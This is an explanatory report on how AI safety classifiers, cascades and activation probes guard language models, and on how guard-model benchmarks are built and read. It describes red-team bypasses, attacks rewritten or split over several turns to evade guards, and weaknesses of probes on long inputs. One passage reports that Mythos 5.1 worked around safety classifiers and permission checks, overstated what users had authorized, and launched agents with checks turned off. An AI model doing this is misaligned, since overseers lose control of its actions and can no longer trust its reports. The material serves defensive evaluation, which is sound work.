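training score = (1 − ω) × current score + ω × highest score so far

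Using the highest score so far matches how the classifier works in use, because a stopped stream does not resume. But it makes training unstable, because each answer then corrects only one token's score. The developers therefore raised ω from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

### What the 2025 system cost

Anthropic tested a version that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons. Both classifiers were built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model. The guarded system blocked over 95% of attack attempts of kinds not used in training, while Sonnet alone blocked 14%. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7%. On 5,000 real conversations from Claude.ai, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. At that rate, a service with a million conversations a day would have about 3,800 more refusals daily.

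A wider policy causes more wrongful refusals. Classifiers built by the same method, but with rules for all four kinds of weapon, wrongly refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic.

Anthropic also tried prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge the text, using three prompts and no special training. All three setups needed more computation than the trained classifiers, refused more real conversations and stopped fewer attacks. But larger trained classifiers caught more than smaller ones, so shrinking them to save computation would have reduced protection.

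The software around a classifier can also fail. While outside testers were attacking an earlier prototype, one report seemed to show a complete bypass. The cause was an implementation error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

### Reading the answer with its prompt

An answer's meaning can be unclear without its prompt. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with one exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and answer together. It checks the prompt first, then rechecks the exchange at intervals as the generator writes. The server caches its computation on earlier text, so it doesn't have to reprocess that text at each check. The existing input classifier worked well as the exchange classifier without additional training.

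The change made the system about 50% more expensive. The old output classifier was a smaller model, and now a Haiku-sized model had to read the answers as well as the prompts.

To measure the benefit, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for attacks that worked across eight dangerous questions. An attack counted as a high-risk finding if it got answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers made 13 high-risk findings in 695,000 attempts against the old design and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, about half the rate per attempt.

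However, two findings is a small number. If the designs were equally strong and the findings independent, the exchange classifier would still have had two or fewer of the 15 about a quarter of the time. These counts therefore add only modest support to the argument for reading both sides of an exchange, which is convincing by itself.

### Two classifiers in sequence

The next step was a cascade, in which a cheap check screens everything and passes only doubtful cases to a more expensive one. The first classifier was an internal model about a third of the size and cost of the second, which was based on Claude Haiku 4.5. When the first classifier flags an exchange, it sends the exchange to the second instead of blocking it, so it can have a low threshold and a high false positive rate without annoying users. Anthropic set it to flag the vast majority of known attacks, and it escalated about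 10% of traffic.

If the first stage costs 1 per exchange and the second costs 3, the average cost is:

average cost = first stage + share escalated × second stage = 1 + 0.10 × 3 = 1.3

Suppose the first classifier uses 1 unit of compute, the second uses 3, and the cascade escalates 10% of traffic, for an average of 1.3 units. The first stage accounts for 77% of that total, which matches the share Cunningham and colleagues report. Running the second classifier on everything would use about 2.3 times as much compute as the cascade. With these figures, the cascade saves compute as long as it escalates less than two thirds of traffic.

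In practice, the whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. The newer second-stage model and more efficient software alone reduced compute threefold, so the cascade itself contributed a further factor of about 1.8, somewhat less than the simple arithmetic predicts. A team with an old guard model might reduce compute more by updating it than by putting another model in front of it.

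In a cascade, the second classifier can't catch violations that the first one passes. Suppose the first stage escalates 98% of violations, and the second would catch 90% if it read everything. Together they catch between 88% and 90%, depending on how much their misses overlap. Testers made five high-risk findings against the cascade in 569,000 attempts, almost exactly the exchange classifier's rate, so the first stage doesn't seem to have reduced protection much.

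Halving the share of escalated traffic to 5% would only reduce the average cost from 1.3 to 1.15. The first stage accounted for most of the cost, so a further large saving required a much cheaper first stage.

### How a probe works

A probe is a very small classifier, and the activations it reads are the numbers the generator computes at each layer as it processes a token. Since the generator has to compute them anyway, the probe needs only one multiplication and one addition for each number it reads. Its formula is:

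z = w · a + b, score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here a is the list of activations for the current token, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a learned constant. The raw score z is the sum of each activation times its weight, plus b. The second formula converts z to a number between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues used activations from every layer because probes that read fewer layers caught fewer attacks.

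For a generator with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, a probe that reads every activation takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard model with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many. But a probe works only with the generator it was trained on, and its threshold can stop working after an update, as the previous section described. A company that rents a closed model usually can't access the activations.

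A single token's score is unreliable. One odd word can produce a high score in a harmless answer, and in a streaming system one flag stops the rest of the answer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore trained the probe on raw scores averaged over 16 neighboring tokens. If 15 tokens have a raw score of −4 and one has 10, the odd token alone would get a score of almost 1, but the average is about −3.1, which converts to a score of 0.04.

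The averaging delays detection slightly. If raw scores jump from −4 to 4 when a violation starts, the 16-token average reaches zero after eight tokens, about 0.13 seconds at 60 tokens a second. Much longer windows worked less well. In use, the system instead keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because that requires storing only one number.

Streaming makes training harder too, since each label describes a whole exchange but the probe has to score every token. Suppose two answers open with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. If all tokens counted equally, training would push the scores for the shared paragraph toward 0.5. The developers instead weighted each token's error by its averaged raw score:

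weight of token t = e^(z_t) / Σ e^(z_s)

The sum covers all the scored tokens in the exchange. If three tokens have averages of −4, −4 and 4, the third gets more than 99.9% of the weight. The probe can therefore give a harmless opening a low score without penalty, because the opening hardly counts. A confident flag in a harmless exchange counts heavily. In Anthropic's tests, averaging and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both worked best.

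### Why a probe and a text classifier complement each other

Cunningham and colleagues compared the probe with both text classifiers from the cascade on about 7,000 exchanges in which testers tried to get weapons information. They set each classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The probe let fewer attacks through than the smaller text classifier and nearly matched the one built from Haiku 4.5, but it wrongly flagged more harmless scientific requests.

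Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked much better than using either alone. Combining the two text classifiers helped only a little, even though it used more compute. The probe and the Haiku classifier ranked the exchanges less similarly than the two text classifiers did, so each was more likely to catch harmful exchanges that the other missed. All three were trained on the same exchanges, which suggests that the difference comes from their inputs. A text classifier has only the text to interpret, while the probe uses the generator's internal processing of that text, which may contain signs of harm that are hard to see in the words.

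The developers chose each combination's weights on the same exchanges they used to compare the combinations, which makes them look slightly better than they would on new data. The effect is probably small for the probe combined with the Haiku classifier, since equal weights did almost as well.

### The complete system

The final system puts the probe first and guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe reads every exchange as the generator writes, and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two raw scores:

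final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

The probe's score therefore still affects the decision after the probe has escalated an exchange. If the probe's raw score is 2 and the classifier's is −1, the combined score is 0.65, which the system compares with its threshold.

The saving comes from a first stage that uses almost no compute, which reduces the average in the formula to 0.055 × 3, or 0.165, about an eighth of the earlier cascade's 1.3. Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold reduction, and a reduction of about 40 times compared with the exchange classifier alone.

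| System | Computation (2025 design = 100) | High-risk findings per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic ran the final system in shadow mode on real traffic during December 2025, and it flagged 0.05%. In the table from Cunningham and colleagues, the fairer comparison is with their rebuilt version of the 2025 design, which refused 0.073%. The improvement is therefore much smaller than it looks against the 0.38% from 2025, which is the figure they use for contrast. The exchange classifier and the first cascade both refused less than the final system. A flag rate includes correct flags, so it isn't quite a false positive rate, although the two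 are probably close when violations are this rare.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They made one high-risk finding, after 30 hours of work. At the 2025 design's rate, the expected number of such findings was about 3.7. No attack got answers to all eight questions that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the system is unbreakable. Paid testers found no attacks on the earlier cascade that worked across all the questions, but experts outside the bounty program later did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. An attacker with more time or money than a bounty hunter could well do better against the final system too. The rates in the table also aren't strictly comparable, because the testing changed along the way, with new rewards and four new questions.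 All eight questions concern weapons, so a company that wants to screen for harassment or bad medical advice can copy the design but will need its own evidence that it works.

### Google's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google DeepMind tested a similar combination on requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from one layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the larger classifier was a Gemini model prompted to give a verdict. The paper covers only inputs, so its results don't show how well a probe would judge answers or stop them partway through.

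The cascade uses two thresholds, a lower one τ₁ and an upper one τ₂:

- If the probe's score is at or below τ₁, the system allows the request.
- If the score is at or above τ₂, the system flags the request.
- If the score is between them, the larger model decides.

With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.9, for example, a request that scored 0.95 would be flagged without a second check. In Anthropic's cascade, a high probe score always leads to a second check. Google's rule skips that check, so it relies on the probe being right when it is confident. The developers choose the thresholds by trying many pairs on validation data and comparing cost with error.

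The probe that Google selected had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A cascade that sent about 8% of cases to Flash had a lower error than either alone. Sending more cases than the optimal share increased the error, because Flash then overruled some of the probe's correct decisions. Google also reports that a cascade beat Flash's accuracy at about one fiftieth of its cost. If all requests were equally long, checking 8% of them with Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as checking them all, so probably either the escalated requests were shorter than average or the one-fiftieth figure comes from a cascade that escalated fewer. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

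Long inputs caused the most serious failures. Google trained most of its probes on short text because training on long inputs cost 22 times as much. It then tested them on inputs of up to about a million tokens.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
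| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Probe that uses the highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Selected probe (highest-scoring window) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The first probe fails on long inputs because a short harmful passage barely changes the average score. If 50 tokens have a raw score of 10 and the other 900,000 have −1, the average is about −0.999. An attention probe learns which tokens should count most, but the many harmless tokens in a very long input still outweighed the few harmful ones.

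Using the highest-scoring tokens solves that problem, but a longer harmless input has more chances to contain a token with a high score. As a compromise, the selected probe calculates a weighted average for every window of ten tokens and uses the highest, so a harmful passage stands out but a single odd token matters less. It did nearly as well on long inputs as the attention probe trained on them.

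The kind of probe mattered more than the random starting point used in training. Google trained each kind 100 times from different starting points, and switching from the simplest kind to the best one reduced error over 13 times as much as picking the best run typically did.

The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten to get past safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21%, respectively. A cascade can't catch the attacks that its probe confidently passes. Anthropic's published comparison of probes and text classifiers doesn't show how they perform on longer inputs, because Cunningham and colleagues cut the exchanges to 20,000 tokens. Developers of a product that accepts whole books or code repositories should test its probe on inputs of that length.

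### Classifiers on current models

Google used these findings to deploy probes against misuse in its public Gemini products. OpenAI also used a two-stage design for GPT-5 in 2025, as Cunningham and colleagues note. A fast classifier first decided whether a conversation was about biology, and a classifier that needed more compute ran only if it was. A topic filter is easier to build than a filter for suspicious requests, but it escalates harmless conversations on the topic too, such as biology students' homework questions. The compute it requires therefore depends on how often users bring up the topic.

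Anthropic's classifiers for its Claude Fable models still learn from a constitution, and they deliberately block what Anthropic calls a "safety margin" of content that is very likely harmless but close to the forbidden area. At Fable 5's launch in June 2026, the margin covered almost all of biology. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that asking "What is protein?" switched a user to a weaker model, though the question got a normal answer by the time the article appeared.

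The August update let through many more questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A more accurate classifier wouldn't help users in those fields, because the policy itself restricts their work.

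Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, which followed in September, reports that the company chose a wider safety margin on cybersecurity because the model had become better at cyberattacks. Fable 5.1 does allow users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Its safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. The system card defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", whereas Anthropic's August announcement also counted harmless requests inside the safety margin. Under the system card's definition, a company could widen its margin, block more harmless work and still report fewer false positives.

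A developer can put stricter classifiers on the public version of a model and still give some customers wider access. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes Mythos's more permissive safeguards as the only difference. A hospital's research lab may therefore get more from applying for Mythos than from waiting for a better classifier.

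A generator that acts as an agent can also interfere with its own screening. During internal use, Anthropic found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. Even more rarely, it launched other agents with permission checks turned off. Together, these cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. In the cases Anthropic found, the model was trying to finish the user's task.

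## Testing a classifier and finding what it misses

Public comparisons of guard models help a developer draw up a shortlist, but they often disagree. For example, gpt-oss-safeguard came first when Calvi and colleagues tested guards on unfamiliar policy categories, but thirteenth in a 2026 comparison of 14 guards. The two tests used different content and rules, so neither result reliably predicts how well the guard would work for a product with its own rules.

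### A comparison of 14 guard models

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 open models on 79,331 English prompts, 54.7% of them labeled unsafe. The table shows seven of these models, with false positive rates calculated from the study's reported recall and precision. The study's accuracy figures are consistent with these rates, but one of its charts implies higher rates for every model in the table except Qwen Guard.

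| Model | Parameters | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 4 billion | 84.0% | 68.8% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 8 billion | 77.3% | 74.9% | 31% |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 73.8% | 72.9% | 33% |
| PoliteGuard | 0.11 billion | 58.7% | 56.9% | 54% |
| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 45.5% | 82.2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 33.3% | 78.5% | 11% |
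| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 24.9% | 80.7% | 7% |

Harsh and colleagues rank the models by recall because they consider missed harm worse than a false flag. Qwen Guard, the four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, ranks first. Llama Guard 4 misses two thirds of the unsafe prompts, and gpt-oss-safeguard misses three quarters. But a program that flagged everything would rank first with 100% recall, and its F1 of 70.7% would be higher than that of eight of the 14 models.

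PoliteGuard is a good example of a classifier that this ranking favors. Intel built it to detect rudeness, and Harsh and colleagues counted its "impolite" label as unsafe. It has a higher recall than Llama Guard 4, but only 56.9% of its flags are correct, compared with 54.7% for random flags.

Qwen Guard ranks first because Harsh and colleagues counted its "controversial" label as unsafe, which raised recall from 46.8% to 84.0% and lowered precision from 89.1% to 68.8%. If they had counted the label as safe, the model would have ranked tenth. Its false positive rate would then have been about 7%, the same as gpt-oss-safeguard's, but its recall would have been nearly twice as high. So Qwen Guard does better than gpt-oss-safeguard on this data either way, but by much less than the ranking suggests.

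The study found no clear link between size and recall. The correlation between recall and the logarithm of the parameter count was 0.21, and with only 14 models, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about half the time. Size is therefore a poor basis for choosing among these 14. Because the models also differ in training data, policy and settings, the result doesn't show whether a larger version of the same guard would have higher recall.

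### What the labels measure

All the acceptable prompts and 73% of the unsafe ones come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from web pages. Their labels come from Perspective API, the older moderation tool. A text counts as unsafe if any of seven scores, such as those for threats and profanity, is above 0.5. So on most of this test, a guard does well by agreeing with Perspective.

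Each of those scores is an average for the opening of the sentence and its continuation. The study tested the guards on prompts only, so some labels probably depend on text the guards were not given. The same may be true of BeaverTails, the source of nearly all the other unsafe items, because people labeled its questions together with their answers.

The acceptable items are also unusual. When Harsh and colleagues lowered the cutoff for "unsafe" from 0.5 to 0.3, 28,459 of the 35,938 acceptable items, about four in five, became unsafe. These items are borderline, and a guard that flags one may just have a stricter rule about insults. On the 7,479 items that stay acceptable, Qwen Guard's false positive rate is about 25%, compared with 46% on all the acceptable items. That is still very high, but even these texts are very different from ordinary messages, such as a customer's question about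 a late parcel.

Results differ on two small sets of openly harmful requests. Llama Guard 4 caught 92% of the unsafe requests from HarmBench and 93% of those from StrongREJECT. Qwen Guard caught all of the unsafe HarmBench requests but only 55% of the StrongREJECT ones, where ten of the other 13 models caught more. Together the two sets contain 257 items, about 0.3% of the total, so they have almost no effect on the overall ranking.

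### Which policy each guard applied

Harsh and colleagues report that Llama Guard 4 missed 18.9% of unsafe items in "explicit" categories and 83.0% in "implicit" ones, and suggest that it matches keywords instead of understanding meaning. They don't define the two groups, but 18.9% is the average of the model's miss rates for violence and self-harm, and 83.0% is almost exactly the average for harassment, profanity and threats.

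Profanity is hardly implicit, and keyword matching is the easiest way to find it. A guard that relied on keywords should do well there. The recall figures for single categories fit another explanation better:

| Model | Violence | Self-harm | Harassment | Profanity | Threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 98.0% | 97.7% | 77.8% | 76.3% | 72.6% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 95.6% | 93.1% | 75.9% | 85.0% | 61.2% |
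| EthicalEye | 18.6% | 41.6% | 89.5% | 92.3% | 44.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 80.7% | 81.5% | 18.6% | 12.1% | 20.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 36.5% | 61.3% | 22.9% | 8.6% | 11.4% |

Llama Guard 4's fourteen built-in categories don't include profanity, and none is specifically for harassment or threats. Nemotron Safety Guard's 23 categories include all three. EthicalEye, a small classifier for toxic language, caught more profanity than any other model but missed most of the violence. These models seem to be doing largely what their developers trained them to do. For example, the benchmark counts a miss when Llama Guard 4 passes a sentence with a swear word in it, even though the model's policy doesn't cover profanity.

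The mismatch doesn't necessarily explain every miss. Llama Guard 4's policy covers hate and sexual content, yet it missed 67% of the items labeled as hate speech and 70% of those labeled as sexual. Its definitions may be narrower than Perspective's, or it may have failed to detect content that its own definitions cover. Finding out would require relabeling the items under Llama Guard's rules.

A developer can do this on a small scale by checking a random sample of a guard's misses against the product's policy. Suppose 60% of Llama Guard 4's misses broke none of the product's rules, and everything it caught was a real violation. Its recall for that product would be 33.3 / (33.3 + 0.4 × 66.7), or about 56%, instead of 33%.

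Replacing the guard's category list may not help much. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) ran Llama Guard 4 with its own categories and then with the benchmark's, and measured the chance that a harmful item scores higher than a harmless one. With the benchmark's categories, that chance rose from 0.913 to 0.928 on one set of conversations and fell from 0.803 to 0.802 on another. Either the original list was not the problem, or the guard made little use of the new one.

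Some harm is implicit. For example, "I know which school your daughter goes to" can be a threat, though it contains no violent word. Threats had the lowest average recall of the eight categories, at 43%, and even Qwen Guard missed 27% of them. But the labels come from Perspective, which may also miss veiled threats, so these results are weak evidence about how guards handle them.

### Why gpt-oss-safeguard scores well in one test and badly in another

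OpenAI reported an F1 of 82.9% for the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard on OpenAI's own moderation set, but the same model scored 38.0% in the 14-model comparison.

*AprielGuard* (2025), which presents a competing guard, notes that gpt-oss-safeguard comes without a default policy, so AprielGuard's developers wrote one for their comparison. Every published score for gpt-oss-safeguard therefore partly measures the policy it was given. OpenAI supplied both the policy and the data for its own test, so the two probably agreed. Harsh and colleagues wrote a prompt for each harm category but don't print them, so readers can't check whether the rules matched Perspective's labels.

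Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, published in partnership with NVIDIA, includes the policy given to the model. The policy lists nine kinds of violation, including weapons, fraud, self-harm encouragement and exposure of private information. It allows "benign mentions" in education, news or fiction, and one of its examples permits a steamy romance scene between consenting adults. It has no rule against swearing. A classifier that applied this policy perfectly would pass much of the profanity and sexual text that Harsh and colleagues count as unsafe, so its recall on their data would be poor.

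If the unpublished prompts had similar gaps, those gaps could explain the low scores on profanity. They are a less convincing explanation for violence, where gpt-oss-safeguard caught 36.5% of unsafe items and Llama Guard 4 caught 80.7%. The published results don't show whether gpt-oss-safeguard passed sentence fragments containing no request because its policy was written for requests, or whether it simply performed badly.

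Other guards may face the same difficulty as more of them accept a policy at run time. According to *SafePyramid* (2026), most benchmarks define safety through fixed labels, and there has been little systematic testing of how well a guard applies a policy it has just received. *SafePyramid* attempts to test this, and some of its policies use concepts that the guard has to learn from the policy itself.

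### What other comparisons measure

To build *GuardSet-X*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) extracted over 1,000 real rules from more than 150 policy documents in eight fields, including finance, law, education and social media. Language models with weak safety training then wrote examples that break each rule, and the team had each example rewritten as an acceptable text on the same topic. The dataset has more than 100,000 items, about half of them violations.

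No guard leads in every field. IBM's smaller Granite Guardian has the best F1 in finance, 90.4%, and MD-Judge 2 has the best in cybersecurity, 89.1%. GPT-4o, a general model used as a judge, leads on social media. Llama Guard 4's F1 ranges from 5.3% on rules drawn from the EU AI Act to 83.5% on cybersecurity. The Act bans practices such as subliminal manipulation, which Llama Guard 4 has no category for.

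These scores are worse than they look, because flagging everything gives an F1 of 66.7% on a set where half the items are violations. The best guard on code generation reached only 64.0%.

The study's finding on size calls for the same caution. Kang and colleagues report that Llama Guard 3 has a higher average F1 with one billion parameters than with eight billion, 48.5% to 42.3%. But in every field, between 48% and 50% of the smaller model's flags are correct, which is what random flagging would achieve. The larger model misses more violations, but in some fields, including cybersecurity, it can distinguish violations from acceptable text.

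GuardBench, released in 2024 by Bassani and Sanchez, combines 40 existing datasets and tests 13 models. According to Harsh and colleagues, most of these models are versions of Llama Guard or older moderation tools, and each dataset uses its own definition of unsafe content. GuardBench is useful for seeing how much a guard's score varies between datasets. It came out before Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard, so its original results can't be used to compare those three.

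Artificial Analysis used 7,232 prompts from three public sets: 1,699 from WildGuardTest, 5,083 from ToxicChat and 450 from XSTest, which tests for over-blocking. It ran most guards with the instructions their developers recommend and wrote a policy only for those that need one, which is fairer than giving them all the same prompt. The headline score weights the three sets equally, so one XSTest prompt counts about 11 times as much as one from ToxicChat. WildGuard has an advantage on a third of the score because its training data comes from the same project as WildGuardTest.

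NVIDIA makes several of the guards in this comparison, though Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently. The comparison scored no answers, so a developer choosing an output check would have to assume that a guard that judges prompts well also judges answers well, which isn't always true.

| Comparison | Content | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh and colleagues | 79,331 prompts | Mostly Perspective's toxicity scores |
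| GuardBench | 40 existing datasets | Each dataset's own rules |
| Kang and colleagues | Over 100,000 statements, requests and conversations | Rules from over 150 policy documents |
| Artificial Analysis | 7,232 prompts | Three public datasets |

Whether Llama Guard 4 or Qwen3Guard scores higher depends on the test. Qwen3Guard had far higher recall in the 14-model comparison. It also scores higher on answers in Wizwand's *Binary safety classification on Nemotron Response* (2026), a page on a site that collects published scores, with an F1 of 77% to Llama Guard 4's 58%. Llama Guard 4 scores higher on both sets in the misuse monitoring benchmark, 0.913 to 0.897 and 0.803 to 0.634. A team that relied only on the 14-model comparison could pick the weaker guard for the kind of content in the misuse monitoring benchmark.

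### Specialist fields

One specialist request from Choi and colleagues asks how to use *voir dire*, the questioning of potential jurors, to exclude people with diverse viewpoints. *Voir dire* is a normal part of a trial, so a guard has to identify the aim of the request to detect the problem.

The ExpGuard test set has 2,275 items from finance, medicine and law. The table shows F1 for prompts and answers.

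| Guard | Prompts | Answers | Medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 93.3% | 92.7% | 86.2% |
| WildGuard | 84.4% | 77.4% | 62.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 71.1% | 84.2% | 81.9% |
| ShieldGemma (9 billion parameters) | 17.3% | 9.3% | 20.7% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.5% | 0.6% | 2.0% |

WildGuard scores 13 points higher than Llama Guard 3 on prompts, but 7 points lower on answers and 19 points lower on medical answers. A hospital that used the prompt scores to choose between them would have picked the worse classifier for checking outputs.

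ExpGuard's lead should be discounted somewhat, because the same process produced its training data and the test. Professionals also checked fewer of the labels than "expert-annotated" suggests. They checked only the financial items, and they were authors of the paper who work in banking. They agreed closely with the language models' labels.

The team also trained ExpGuard without the specialist data. F1 on prompts fell to 85.3%, about WildGuard's level, but on answers it fell only to 92.0%. The specialist data accounts for most of ExpGuard's lead on prompts but little of its lead on answers. This fits the idea that harmful content tends to be explicit in answers but only implied in technical questions.

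### Languages and cultures

A guard's rank in English can be a poor predictor of its rank in another language. Wizwand's *Safety Moderation on Public Safety Benchmark Suite Average (EN)* (2026) and *Safety Moderation on Wild Guard AR* (2026) list F1 scores for the same models in English and Arabic, respectively.

| Guard | English tests | Arabic test |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 86% | 49% |
| MD-Judge | 85% | 10% |
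| Llama Guard 3 | 81% | 64% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 78% | 77% |

The two guards that score highest in English score lowest of these four in Arabic. The columns come from different tests, so the size of each drop doesn't isolate the effect of language. But PolyGuard-Qwen's score barely changes, so the Arabic test probably isn't much harder for every guard.

Scores also vary between multilingual tests, as they did for Nemotron 3.5. NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3 Overview* (2025) lists scores for the older Nemotron Safety Guard ranging from 67.0 on XSafety to 95.4 on MultiJail.

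Translated tests also tend to leave out local harms, such as a rumor about a town election. Kang and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in *GuardSet-X*, whose rules come mostly from Western institutions and global platforms. In *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, Pakzad (2026) argues for testing guards in each language and context where people will use them, and for giving guards tools such as web search. Search could help with a recent local rumor, but it would slow the check.

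### Harm that builds over several turns

A user can ask for a dangerous procedure one innocent-looking step at a time. A guard that checks only the latest message is unlikely to detect this.

Guards can do better on a whole conversation than on a single request, even when the conversation reveals the user's intent gradually. Kang and colleagues compared F1 scores on the two. Of the 14 guards that performed well enough to compare, 12 scored higher on conversations about code and 13 on conversations about cybersecurity, with an average gain of over five points. Kang and colleagues think the extra context, including the assistant's replies, makes the harm easier to recognize.

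In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Llama Guard 4 scored 0.913 with its own categories on harmful tasks split into parts. Changing how the conversation was laid out for the guard made almost no difference on these tasks. But this score measures ranking across all thresholds, so a guard could reach 0.913 and still catch few violations at a false positive rate that users would accept.

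To test whether a guard catches harm that appears only when messages are combined, a developer can run it on each message alone and then on the whole conversation. This test is useful for conversations where people see a violation in the whole but not in any single message. If the guard catches only 5 of 50 such conversations, a good average score on ordinary conversations won't help the product much.

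### Retrieved documents

Many products fetch documents for the generator to use, and some also pass them to the guard. The extra text can change the guard's verdict in either direction. A news report about a poisoning could make a harmless answer about food safety look dangerous. Twenty pages of product manual could make the guard miss one harmful paragraph, and long inputs caused similar failures in some of Google's probes. Harsh and colleagues tested prompts without retrieved documents, as did Artificial Analysis, so their scores don't show how often this happens.

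A developer can measure how retrieved documents affect a guard's verdicts by running the guard on the same exchanges with and without the documents and counting the verdicts that change. Suppose the guard flags 10 of 1,000 acceptable exchanges without documents. With documents, it flags 35 others and clears 5 of the original 10. The false positive rate rises from 1% to 4%, a net increase of 30 flags, but 40 verdicts have changed, and the developer will learn more from reading those 40 exchanges than from comparing the two rates. The documents should be harmless, so that any change is the guard's error, and some should be irrelevant to the question, because real retrieval systems often return irrelevant text.

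### Harmless text that resembles harmful text

Harmless prompts can contain words that often appear in dangerous requests, as in the computing question "How do I kill a process that won't stop?" XSTest contains 250 such prompts, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast.

On this set, Choi and colleagues report an F1 of 94.5% for WildGuard, 88.4% for Llama Guard 3 and 77.7% for the stricter version of NVIDIA's Aegis guard. OpenAI's moderation service scored 57.6%, below the 61.5% that a classifier would get by flagging everything.

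F1 is a poor measure of over-blocking. If one guard catches 180 of 200 unsafe prompts and flags 20 of 250 harmless ones, and another catches 164 unsafe prompts and flags no harmless ones, both have an F1 of 90%. But the first blocks 8% of harmless prompts, a large difference that a customer would notice. Artificial Analysis avoids this problem by also reporting the share of safe content that each guard allows.

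XSTest has only 250 harmless prompts, so it can't cover the vocabulary of every trade. A pest control company needs its own list of harmless questions about poison, traps and killing wasps, and a pharmacy needs one about overdoses. Kang and colleagues' method of rewriting each violation as an acceptable text on the same subject is a good way to produce these lists. It also makes the test harder to pass for a classifier that reacts only to the subject.

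Guards sometimes miss violations more often than they over-block. On the social media part of *GuardSet-X*, the average guard had a precision of 70.1% and a recall of 47.9%, so it missed over half the violations.

### A test plan

The first step is to write the product's policy and label items under it. At least two people should label each item without seeing the other's verdict. Plain agreement can look better than it is when violations are uncommon, so it is better to use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

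kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers each call 10% of items violations and agree on 90% of all items. By chance, they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.44, compared with 0.89 for the prompt labels in ExpGuard's financial checks. With a kappa of 0.44, the policy probably needs clearer rules before anyone uses it to test a guard.

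Testing a classifier requires a sample of the product's own traffic, with personal details removed, and a separate set of known violations. The violations can come from user reports, past incidents and staff who write examples, though recall on invented examples is only a rough estimate of recall on real violations.

The test should include answers as well as prompts, in the form the guard will receive them in production. If the guard reads 200-token pieces of an answer, the test should use 200-token pieces. If the product retrieves documents or holds long conversations, the test should include those too. The team should also use the exact policy text, template and label settings it plans to deploy, because changing Qwen Guard's "controversial" setting alone moved it from tenth place to first.

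Testers should then split the results by category and by language, and each group must be large enough to give a useful estimate. If a guard catches 27 of 30 violations in a category, its measured recall is 90%, but its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 98%. With 270 of 300, the range narrows to about 86% to 93%. A team that can't collect 300 examples for every group should focus on the categories where a miss would do the most damage.

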